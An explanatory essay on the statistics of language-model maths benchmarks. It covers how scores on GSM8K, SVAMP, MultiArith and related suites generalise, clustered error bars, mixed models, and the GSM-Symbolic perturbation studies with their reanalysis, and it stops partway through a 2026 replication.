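# Generalisation of language model reasoning results from fixed benchmark suites

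## Word-problem suites and the claims built on them

Researchers usually test a language model's mathematical reasoning on a fixed suite, a published set of questions with reference answers that stays the same over the years so that anyone can compare models. Many of these suites consist of word problems, short stories with quantities in them that take a few steps of arithmetic to solve. Five suites (GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith, GSM-Hard and MATH-500) are used repeatedly, and many claims about how models reason are based on results from them.

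Researchers call a single question in a suite an item. Here is an example: "Mia has 30 stickers. She buys 30 more and then gives 13 to a friend. How many stickers does she have now?" The answer is 47, and the three numbers in the question are the operands. Replacing the name, the objects and the numbers with blanks leaves a template, whose answer is a + b − c. Filling the blanks differently gives a variant. With 42, 7 and 9, for example, the answer becomes 40. Other variants keep the numbers and change the wording or the question.

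A model can answer 47 directly, or it can first write out its working ("30 + 30 = 60, and 60 − 13 = 47"), which is called a chain of thought. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reports results for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On MultiArith, whose problems are much like the sticker problem, Codex solved 44.0% when it answered directly and 95.9% with a chain of thought. A suite score therefore depends on how the model was prompted as well as on the model itself.

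Some claims are instead based on the model's internal states. A model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers at each token's position, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen value from hidden states. For the sticker problem, researchers might run the model on a few thousand variants, save the hidden state at the last token of each, and fit a regression that predicts a + b − c. If the regression beats a stated baseline on variants outside its training set, the value is decodable from those hidden states.

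### Where the items came from

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by paid contractors. Gao and colleagues count 1,319 problems in the test set. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. For variety, the team told the writers not to reuse settings or templates and checked submissions for similarity. However, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, generated seed questions that the writers could adapt or use unchanged.

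MultiArith is older and much narrower. *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (Roy and Roth, 2016) took 600 problems from a website of school worksheets, 100 for each of six pairs of operations. One pair is addition followed by subtraction, so the sticker problem is in effect a MultiArith item. Every number in an item is needed to solve it. Roy and Roth trained their solver on five of the types and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each type left out in turn. It scored 45.2%. Papers that now report a single accuracy over all 600 items no longer use this hold-out, which was the part that tested generalisation.

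Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) built SVAMP because they distrusted earlier suites. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, they deleted the question from each test item, leaving only the story. The best solver at the time still got 77.7% on MAWPS, a 2016 collection that included MultiArith, and 64.4% on another suite, ASDiv-A. In the sticker problem, for example, a solver that has learned to subtract whatever someone gives away can get 47 without the question. Those solvers were small networks trained on the same suites, so the result is better evidence about the suites than about today's models.

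Patel and colleagues then picked 100 seed problems from ASDiv-A and rewrote them by hand. They changed the question, inverted the operation, or added an irrelevant number. One such variant would be "How many more stickers did Mia buy than she gave away?", with answer 17. They produced 1,000 items, about ten per seed, using 26 distinct equation templates.

Gao and colleagues introduced GSM-Hard in the *PAL* paper. They cited an earlier count in which half the numbers in GSM8K were whole numbers from 0 to 8, and they wanted to see how models would handle larger ones. They replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Mia might start with 5,284,113 stickers and end with 5,284,130. A careless replacement can also make the story impossible, for example if the large number replaces the 13 and Mia gives away more stickers than she has.

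MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH dataset, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced. MATH contains 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 of them in the test set. Its sources include the American contests AMC and AIME. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), many of the problems are on a public website. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored their models on 500 of the test problems, which they called a representative subset, and this subset has since circulated as MATH-500.

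Good results on several of these suites are mostly not independent confirmations, because many of the suites share a source. Gao and colleagues evaluated their method on eight datasets of word problems, but these fall into three families: GSM8K with GSM-Hard, ASDiv with SVAMP, and four sets from MAWPS, including MultiArith. GSM-Hard keeps the stories in GSM8K and changes a number in each, so a method that happens to suit those stories will meet them again. The shared stories also make the gap between the two scores useful, since it shows something about the effect of the numbers that neither score shows alone.

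### What exact match counts

For all five suites, a script extracts the final answer from the model's output, standardises its format and compares it with the reference answer. In the sticker problem, only 47 earns the point.

Whole-number answers are easy for a script to score. Competition problems are harder because an answer may be a fraction containing a square root or a pair of coordinates, and the script has to recognise equivalent ways of writing it. *Skywork-Math* (2024), a study of training data for mathematical models, found that the choice among existing scoring scripts changed accuracy on MATH by up to 5%, which is larger than many published improvements.

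Exact match ignores the working, so it can credit faulty working and reject sound working. A chain of thought that runs "30 + 30 = 50, and 50 − 13 = 47" contains two slips but gets full marks because 47 is correct. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), includes a solution about two sisters planting flowers in which the model's working correctly arrives at 5 but its last line gives 6, so exact match marks it wrong.

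After repairing or discarding GSM8K problems on which contractors disagreed, Cobbe and colleagues checked a smaller sample and found disagreement on 1.7%. They took this as the share of problems with outright errors or ambiguities. A model that scores 98% on GSM8K may therefore have very little room to improve.

### The same handful in 2026

Writing out a chain of thought takes time and computing power, so researchers now working on latent reasoning try to move the working into hidden states and have the model output only the answer. These methods are new, but researchers mostly evaluate them with older tests.

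In *Thinking in Latents*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) attach a few learned vectors to the question and run the model over them repeatedly until they stop changing much, before the model answers. They tested this on GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith with two small models. On GSM8K, one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 13.0% when answering directly, 16.0% with the new method and 20.0% with a written chain of thought. For SVAMP, they trained on 700 items and tested on 300. When Patel and colleagues trained on SVAMP, they kept all variants of a seed problem on the same side of the split. Unless the 700/300 split does the same, many test items have variants of the same seed problem in the training data.

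In *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on an enlarged GSM8K training set. At test time, the model alternates between writing a solution and adjusting a latent vector to fit that solution better. It scored 31.5% on GSM8K, 51.5% on SVAMP and 68.0% on MultiArith, ahead of larger models also trained from scratch. Kong and colleagues call SVAMP and MultiArith "out-of-domain" and conclude that "effective mathematical reasoning can emerge" from extra computation at test time.

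The scores don't fit that label well. A model tested outside its domain would normally do worse, but this one does much better, probably because SVAMP and MultiArith problems need one or two operations, while GSM8K problems need up to eight. SVAMP and MultiArith look more like easier problems from the same domain. The paper also lists SVAMP at 4,138 problems, against 1,000 in the original and 300 in the test set of Sheshanarayana and colleagues, so two "SVAMP scores" may not refer to the same test.

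Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, use all five suites, with an enlarged version of GSM8K called GSM8K-Aug. They train a model to compress its working into 32 latent vectors and compare this method with two earlier latent methods, RoT and DLR. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for versions of one four-billion-parameter model.

| Suite | Written chain of thought | RoT | DLR | CALR |
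|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug | 81.2 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 63.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 53.4 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| SVAMP | 84.3 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 77.4 |
| MultiArith | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Unweighted average | 79.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 64.4 |

CALR's average is 7.1 points above DLR's, and more than half of that lead comes from GSM8K-Aug. MultiArith can contribute little, since every method in the table is within three points of a perfect score. Over RoT, CALR gains 26.0 points on GSM8K-Aug but only 2.7 on GSM-Hard, which has the same kind of stories with one larger number. Seven-digit sums are hard for any method that can't write down intermediate results, so this difference doesn't establish that CALR learned the stories and not the arithmetic. But it does make "CALR improves mathematical reasoning by 26 points" an unfair summary.

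### From a score to a claim

AI systems can do mathematics. As of December 2026, they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and the grade-school suites are close to saturated. The 98.3% on MultiArith in the table comes from a small model with ordinary fine-tuning. The useful question about a suite is therefore what its results support. A claim based on a score usually involves one or more of the following steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

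- From these items to new items of the same kind. A model that solves 590 of the 600 MultiArith problems should solve nearly all of the next 600 from the same worksheets. This treats the items as a fair sample of some larger population of questions, which is a shakier assumption for SVAMP, where ten items may share a seed.
- From these items to the same items with other numbers. If a model gets 47 for Mia's stickers, it ought to get 40 with 42, 7 and 9. Codex with a chain of thought fell from 65.6% on GSM8K to about 23% on GSM-Hard. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of solutions and found the wording nearly identical in 16, so the model was mostly setting the problem up as before and then miscalculating. GSM-Symbolic, a later suite that refills GSM8K templates with fresh names and numbers, tests this step without making the numbers enormous.
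- From word problems to other kinds of task. Chain of thought raised Codex's score on MultiArith by 52 points. On a task that asks for strings of words to order ("duck" four times, with a "quack" halfway through) it lowered the score from 81.3% to 68.8%. That task has only 32 items, so the drop amounts to four of them, but it's enough to make one wary of carrying a finding about prompting from arithmetic to everything else.
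- From the tasks to "reasoning". Here the issue is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Kong and colleagues take this step when they go from three suites of school arithmetic to a statement about how mathematical reasoning emerges.

Claims about what happens inside the model need separate evidence that it computes with the values that can be read from it, and accuracy can't provide that evidence. When Wei and colleagues replaced RoT's latent vectors for one problem with those from another, accuracy went from 43% to 42%. Deleting the vectors reduced it to 1%. The model needed something in those positions, but not the working for the problem at hand. DLR failed in a different way, because deleting its latents barely changed the answers even though a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from them.

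Probes have a related problem. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, argues that a probe that seems to find a computed value may be reading the inputs to that value. For example, a regression might recover Mia's intermediate total of 60 from a hidden state. If the state holds a copy of each 30, the regression can add them itself, so its success is not evidence that the model did.

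## From the questions tested to questions not tested

A model that solves 590 of MultiArith's 600 problems scores 98.3%. That score can be used to estimate its accuracy on the same 600 problems if it answered them again, on 600 new problems from the same worksheets, or on school arithmetic by other writers. The best estimate may be 98.3% in all three cases, but it becomes much less certain with each step from the first to the third.

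### One score, several margins of error

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. If only the same 600 items matter, this randomness is the only source of error, and averaging over enough runs makes it negligible. Estimating performance on new items adds a second source of error, because the score also depends on which problems happened to be included in the suite.

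Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for both. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the items as random draws from an unseen population of possible questions. Each item has its own value x, the chance that the model solves it. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

The first term measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and the second measures the luck in individual answers. In one of Miller's examples, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] = 1/6. For a suite of 1,000 items, these are the resulting standard errors (the typical error in a score), in percentage points.

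| Answers per item | Same items | New items from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.9 |

Some researchers instead set the model's sampling temperature to zero, so it always picks the most likely token and repeated runs give the same answers. This removes the error for the same items but doesn't reduce the error for new ones. In Miller's example, the model then either always passes or always fails each item, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4 and leaves the standard error at 1.6 points.

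Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. They wrote the report for NIST, the US standards agency, and tested 22 models on three suites. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the items in a suite but not on the wider population of similar items.

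The right target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer checking that an update broke nothing may need only the same items. A claim about "mathematical reasoning" must hold for new items at least, and usually for new sources too. An evaluator can't use MultiArith to estimate an error bar for new sources, because all its problems come from one website.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

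Psychologists had this argument half a century ago. Suppose an experimenter times many people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they read the nouns faster. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise for those 40 words, but it provides very little evidence about nouns in general, because another sample of 20 nouns and 20 verbs might give the opposite result.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers had been treating participants as a sample, but words as if no others existed. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises the argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that an analysis has to allow for both.

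In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni defines a fixed effect as something that must stay the same for a repeat of the study to count as the same study. A random effect can change between repeats without changing the question. The story in a two-step arithmetic problem is a random effect, because replacing Mia's stickers with Omar's marbles doesn't make it a different test. Treating the story as fixed is harmless if the claim is only about the stories tested, but it becomes the fallacy if the claim is about two-step arithmetic.

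Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ran simulations in which tests that allowed for variation among readers or among words, but not both, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Testing more language models on GSM8K adds no new questions, just as recruiting more readers for the same forty words adds no new words.

The remedy is to treat the items as a random sample too. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that language researchers have little choice, since no experiment could include every possible sentence. In research on human reasoning, the meta-analysis *Intuitive Logic Revisited* likewise points out that people who study syllogisms usually want conclusions about all syllogisms, so they should treat the ones they tested as a sample.

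The standard tool is a mixed model, a regression that contains fixed and random effects together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted one to GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 questions from GSM8K and 50 variants of each. They wanted to know whether models do worse on the variants than on the originals. With their label for the template spelled out, the model is

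Correct ~ Variant + (1|template)

In this formula, whether an answer is correct depends on whether the item is an original or a variant, and each template has its own baseline. The tilde means "depends on", the 1 stands for the baseline, and the bar means "grouped by". The variable Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant.

Because each answer is either right or wrong, the regression predicts log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. If the model solves the original of a typical template 85% of the time and the coefficient on Variant is −0.3, it solves a variant of that template about 81% of the time. On a harder template, where it solves the original 50% of the time, the same coefficient means it solves a variant about 43% of the time. When a template is hard, the original and its variants are all solved less often, so the regression in effect compares each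 original with its own variants.

This formula lets templates differ in difficulty but assumes, probably wrongly, that changing the numbers shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every template. New numbers may leave the sticker problem as easy as before but make another problem require an awkward division. If the effect varies, large drops on a few templates can be mistaken for a general decline. Barr and colleagues found that statistical models that let only the baselines vary can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates. Writing (1 + Variant|template) would give each template its own effect as well as its own baseline.

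Długosz and colleagues tested significance by randomly resampling whole templates 2,000 times and refitting the regression each time. This should restore some of the missing variation, since each sample has a different mix of fragile and sturdy templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

### What fifty variants are worth

In an example from Barr and colleagues, a tester records 56 meals and finds that cats eat more of one recipe than of another. Only seven cats took part, so the evidence is weaker than 56 meals from 56 cats would be. Variants of a template are like meals eaten by the same cat.

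A suite with GSM-Symbolic's layout of 100 templates with 50 variants each would have 5,000 items. If a model got 85% of them right and its answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15/5,000), or 0.5 points. But a model that fails one variant of a template is more likely to fail the others. If any two answers on the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the model's success rate would vary between templates with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

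The average of m answers, each with variance v and with correlation r between each pair, has variance v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. If the answers were independent, the variance would be v/m. The ratio of the two, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect. With m = 50 and r = 0.5, it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 answers give as much information about the average as 5,000/25.5, or about 196, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √25.5, from 0.5 to about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval widens from 84 to 86 to about 80 to 90.

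Writing more variants of each template adds little information. A template with m variants is equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent items, where r is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. This number approaches 1/r as m grows, so when r is 0.5, a template is never equivalent to more than two independent items.

| Variants per template | Total answers | Effective items | Standard error (points) |
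|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 2.5 |

Spreading the same 5,000 answers over 1,000 templates, with five variants each, would cut the standard error to about 0.9 points. Variants are easy to produce because a program can fill in the blanks, whereas a person has to write each new template. Having many variants is still useful for studying how the model's performance on one template changes with the numbers, which is a separate question from how well it does on templates in general.

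The result is sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 answers would be equivalent to about 850 independent ones. Miller avoids this assumption by computing a clustered standard error from the data. For every pair of items in the same group, the calculation multiplies their deviations from the average score, and the variance includes the sum of these products. Pairs that the model gets both right or both wrong increase the standard error.

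In results from Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, where several questions share a passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same school problems in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Under the design effect formula, and assuming equal-sized groups within each suite, these ratios imply within-group correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore believable for variants of one template but may be high. SVAMP has about ten items per seed problem, so its 1,000 items would be equivalent to about 180 independent items at a correlation of 0.5 and about 270 at 0.3.

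These calculations concern a single model's score. A comparison between two models is often more reliable because both are tested on the same hard items. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and computing the standard error from those differences, clustered where necessary. In Miller's example, this removes a third of the variance if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time still takes about 970 independent items. On the same assumptions, a test of 300 items, the size Sheshanarayana and colleagues used for SVAMP, can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more. This threshold is higher if the items share seeds.

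None of these methods is new. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating clustered errors and paired comparisons, describes every routine in the library as decades old. The library adds implementations that work with the files evaluators have.

### Predicting a sixth suite

The same reasoning applies when suites take the place of items. Suppose a model's true scores on five suites (the scores it would get with unlimited items from each source) average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and someone wants to predict its score on a sixth.

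The sixth suite will differ from the average of all such suites by about 10 points. The average of the five suites also typically differs from that overall average, by 10/√5, or 4.5 points. Adding the squares gives 100 + 20 = 120, so the prediction has a standard deviation of about 11 points and a 95% range of about 48% to 92%. If the 10 points is an estimate from only five suites, the range widens to roughly 40% to 100%.

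Adding items to the existing suites barely reduces the uncertainty about the score on a new suite. If each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, item noise adds about 0.3 to the variance of 120. Testing on ten suites would lower the standard deviation to 10.5, but no number of suites could lower it below 10, because a new suite would still differ from those tested.

For word problems, the standard deviation between suites can be much larger than ten points. CALR, the latent method of Wei and colleagues, scored between 16.8% and 99.7% on four suites, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Differences between methods vary less. CALR's lead over DLR averaged 7.1 points across the four suites, with a standard deviation of 6.6. Allowing for the uncertainty in that average, its predicted lead on a fifth suite is 7.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.4, so CALR could plausibly have no lead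 on a new suite.

The suites are a convenience sample, meaning one that researchers use because it is easy to get, but all of the above assumes a random draw from some population of suites. Baayen and colleagues use the term for participants whom psychologists recruit from a nearby university. Researchers pick GSM8K or SVAMP because earlier papers report scores on it and a script can mark the answers. Some suites also share stories, so five of those count as fewer than five independent draws.

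Standard errors reflect only the variation among the suites tested. If every suite consists of tidy problems with one numerical answer, that variation can't be used to estimate how much results would differ on problems where a needed number is missing or a rough estimate is enough. The 11 points is therefore closer to a minimum than to a realistic margin for "mathematical reasoning".

It isn't possible to estimate the variation between suites from a single suite. Yarkoni gives an example of this problem from psychology. A replication project at 31 sites, with over 2,000 participants, tested whether describing a criminal's face makes people worse at recognising it later. The project found the effect and called it robust, but every site had used the same video. Yarkoni refitted the data with an assumed variance for the choice of video, smaller than the variance between sites in the data. The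 95% interval then included effects in the opposite direction. Leaving this variance out also involves an assumption, that the choice of video makes exactly zero difference.

Evaluators could do the same for a claim that rests on GSM8K alone by assuming a plausible spread between suites and checking whether the claim still holds. With the 10 points used above, a prediction from one suite to another has a standard deviation of 14 points.

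### Generalisability studies of language models

Generalisability theory is a framework from educational testing for problems with several sources of variation at once. An analyst names the object of measurement, such as students or models, and the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different, such as tasks, raters or suites. The analyst then estimates how much variance each facet contributes, alone and in combination, and uses a decision study to calculate how many tasks or raters a reliable score would need. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), where language models mark student essays, treats both the writing tasks and the raters as samples from larger universes.

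Several 2026 papers apply this with language models as the thing being tested, though on subjects other than mathematics. The most relevant is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), because it treats benchmarks as a random facet. It covers five models on four safety benchmarks, each under four scaffolds (the software and instructions wrapped around a model). The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model's standing relative to the others depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper also reports a reliability coefficient, where 1 would mean that the ranking carries over perfectly to new benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient was 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00 in three alternative versions of the analysis, and the interval included zero each time. Five models are too few to estimate it precisely, but these results show that a high value shouldn't be assumed.

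*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) uses a decision study to estimate how many raters a reliable comparison of models would need. Three people rated the emojis that various models produced for 290 sentences. The reliability of the models' average ratings was 0.336, and reaching the conventional 0.8 would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences. Differences between models accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation in ratings. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, first when one was excluded and last when another was excluded.

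*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains why adding items doesn't fix a design like this. When language models judge other models' answers, some judges favour some systems. The error from that favouritism shrinks as judges are added, but adding items has no effect on it. Word-problem suites are marked by a script instead of judges, but the same algebra applies with suites in place of judges. If some methods happen to suit GSM8K's stories, they will have the same advantage on another thousand GSM8K stories.

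### A population that nobody can list

One objection is that random sampling needs a population to sample from, and nobody can list all word problems, let alone all reasoning tasks. Miller describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A critic could fairly ask what a standard error of 2.5 points refers to when the items came from paid contractors rather than a random sample.

Part of the answer is to define the population of questions by a rule instead of a list. Mia's sticker problem, with whole numbers from 1 to 99 and a positive answer, has 808,599 versions. A program can draw a thousand of them at random, and the resulting error bar then correctly describes the uncertainty about a model's accuracy on all of them. That population is tiny and rather dull, but researchers can widen it in stated steps by adding stories, pairs of operations or irrelevant numbers. MultiArith,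 with its six fixed pairs of operations, already comes close to having such a rule.

Yarkoni describes widening a claim as a trade-off between precision and breadth. Each additional factor that an analysis treats as a sample broadens the claim and usually makes the estimate less certain. A researcher can choose a narrow population with a tight interval or a broad one with a loose interval, but can't use the tight interval to support the broad claim.

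The objection still largely holds for new sources. No rule generates all the questions that count as "mathematical reasoning", and any list of suites will leave out something that a reader cares about. But even a partial description of the population is better than none, because readers can dispute it. If a paper says that its result covers English word problems of two to eight steps with whole-number answers, a critic can point out that this excludes fractions and Swahili, and test those. If a paper names no population, each reader assumes one, and the title usually leads them to assume a broad one.

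## Changing the numbers and meeting questions seen before

If a model solves Mia's sticker problem but fails an edited version, its success on the original may have depended on something the edit removed. What was removed depends on the kind of edit. The table gives an example of each of four kinds and the main reason, other than memorisation, that a model might do worse after that edit.

| Change | Example | Answer | Other reason for a drop |
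|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Mia owned 30 stickers, bought another 30 and gave a friend 13. How many are left?" | 47 | Unclear wording |
| New numbers, same steps | 42, 7 and 9 instead of 30, 30 and 13 | 40 | Harder arithmetic |
| New steps | Mia gives away a quarter of all her stickers instead of 13 | 45 | A harder problem |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of the stickers she buys are slightly smaller than the rest | 47 | A clause that seems to matter |

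Rewording a question leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the original may recognise it and still answer correctly. A good score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence against memorisation. If a model scores badly, it could be relying on the exact wording, or the new wording could be less clear.

Changing the numbers in a question is the most direct test for memorised answers, because the original answer is no longer correct. But the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, as they do in GSM-Hard.

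Adding steps to a problem also prevents a model from reusing a memorised solution, but it usually changes how hard the problem is. A drop in accuracy is then difficult to interpret without a separate measure of difficulty, such as how often people solve each version. Adding an irrelevant clause doesn't change the calculation. A model that answers 42 has subtracted the five smaller stickers, either because it tries to use every number or because it inferred that the clause was included for a reason.

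Scoring errors and random sampling can also affect all of these tests. Scoring scripts often take the last number in a response as the answer, so they mark "Mia has 47 stickers, 13 fewer than before" wrong when the correct answer is 47. Because of random sampling, a model may also fail an unedited item that it passed earlier.

### GSM-Symbolic in 2024

The best-known test of this kind, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. Each template listed the names and numbers that could change, the range of each number, and any conditions needed to keep the answer a whole number. The researchers reviewed ten random variants of each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

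They produced 50 variants of each template and arranged them into 50 sets of 100 questions, with one variant of every original question in each set. They tested 25 models. Most were open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples with a chain of thought.

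For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the 50 new scores. The drop from the original score to the new ones was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B but larger for Gemma2-9B and several Phi models. Scores stayed close to the original ones when only the names changed, fell further when the numbers changed, and fell further still when both changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the models' training data.

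GSM-Symbolic also changed the number of steps needed to solve a question. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a lower rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time.

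The last test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the published example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%. Giving the models eight worked solutions to the same question, with other numbers and no distracting clause, generally didn't restore their scores.

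Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning formally. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but a score on 100 questions is noisy. Suppose a model averages 80% and its results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. Its scores on the sets will then have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 2.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13 points. The observed ranges are therefore roughly what one would expect from any model that solves some variants of a template and fails others.

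The 21 out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than their variants for some ordinary reason, nearly every model would do better on them. A result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 2,200 tries, but that figure assumes that the models' results are independent and that the two kinds of question are equally hard.

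Results on the longer questions are also hard to interpret. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones, so some decline is expected. A constant error rate wouldn't make the decline speed up, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took the acceleration as a sign of pattern matching. But they acknowledge that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The discount in the phone problem requires a comparison and a percentage, and both may be harder than multiplying a rate by a number of minutes.

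### Larger integers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues extracted every integer written in digits and found systematically larger ones in the variants than in the originals, which is an ordinary reason why the variants might be harder. At some sizes, the share of integers up to that size differs between the two sets by 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to the original numbers and reported that the range didn't increase significantly.

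To find out whether this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its integers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The logarithm goes up by 1 when a number becomes ten times larger, which adds a digit. For the sticker problem, γ is 1.48 + 1.48 + 1.11 = 4.07. With 42, 7 and 9 it is 3.42, so that variant should be slightly easier if difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. Starting the original problem with 5,284,113 stickers raises γ to 9.31. γ is only a rough guide to difficulty because it ignores fractions, the type of operation and words such as "three" and "half", and because 20 × 50 has the same γ as 25 × 40.

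They then added the digit load to their mixed model, the regression that allows each template its own baseline difficulty:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|template)

The coefficient on Variant now measures the difference between original questions and variants with the same digit load. Before this correction, 8 of the 20 retested open-weight models showed a significant change. After it, four of those eight no longer did. In three of those four, larger numbers also predicted more errors.

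A non-significant drop can still be real. There is only one set of 100 original questions, so under the same assumptions as before (80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5), the score on them has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A model would have to lose about 5.5 points for the drop to be significant. Only 8 of the 20 models had significant drops, but most of the others could still have lost two or three points. The experiment therefore did not demonstrate a failure in every model, though it doesn't rule out small drops in most of them.

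Długosz and colleagues also tried to separate arithmetic errors from reasoning errors. For the eight models with significant changes, they rewrote the worked examples in four ways. Two versions used ordinary language, one of them with the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a Python function, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic. If a model loses accuracy on the variants when it calculates for itself but not when Python does, the problem is probably its arithmetic rather than its reasoning.

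Phi-2 fits that description, since its gap between originals and variants remained with both ordinary-language prompts and vanished with both kinds of code. For Gemma-2b, the gap vanished when the headings made it list the quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply with the new ordinary-language prompts, and it often returned nothing.

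For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the gap appeared only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers explained little or none of it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models other than learned patterns, although they couldn't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. All the models in the study have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how a frontier model (one of the strongest of its time) would do.

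### Clauses that might be relevant

Details in a school exercise usually have a purpose, so someone told that five kiwis were smaller than average may leave them out of the count without misunderstanding the arithmetic. A replication in March 2026 tested whether this kind of ambiguity caused the large drops.

Apple had published the GSM-Symbolic variants but not the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distracting clause for each of 1,000 variants (10 from each of 100 templates), and 945 of the clauses were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified these as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

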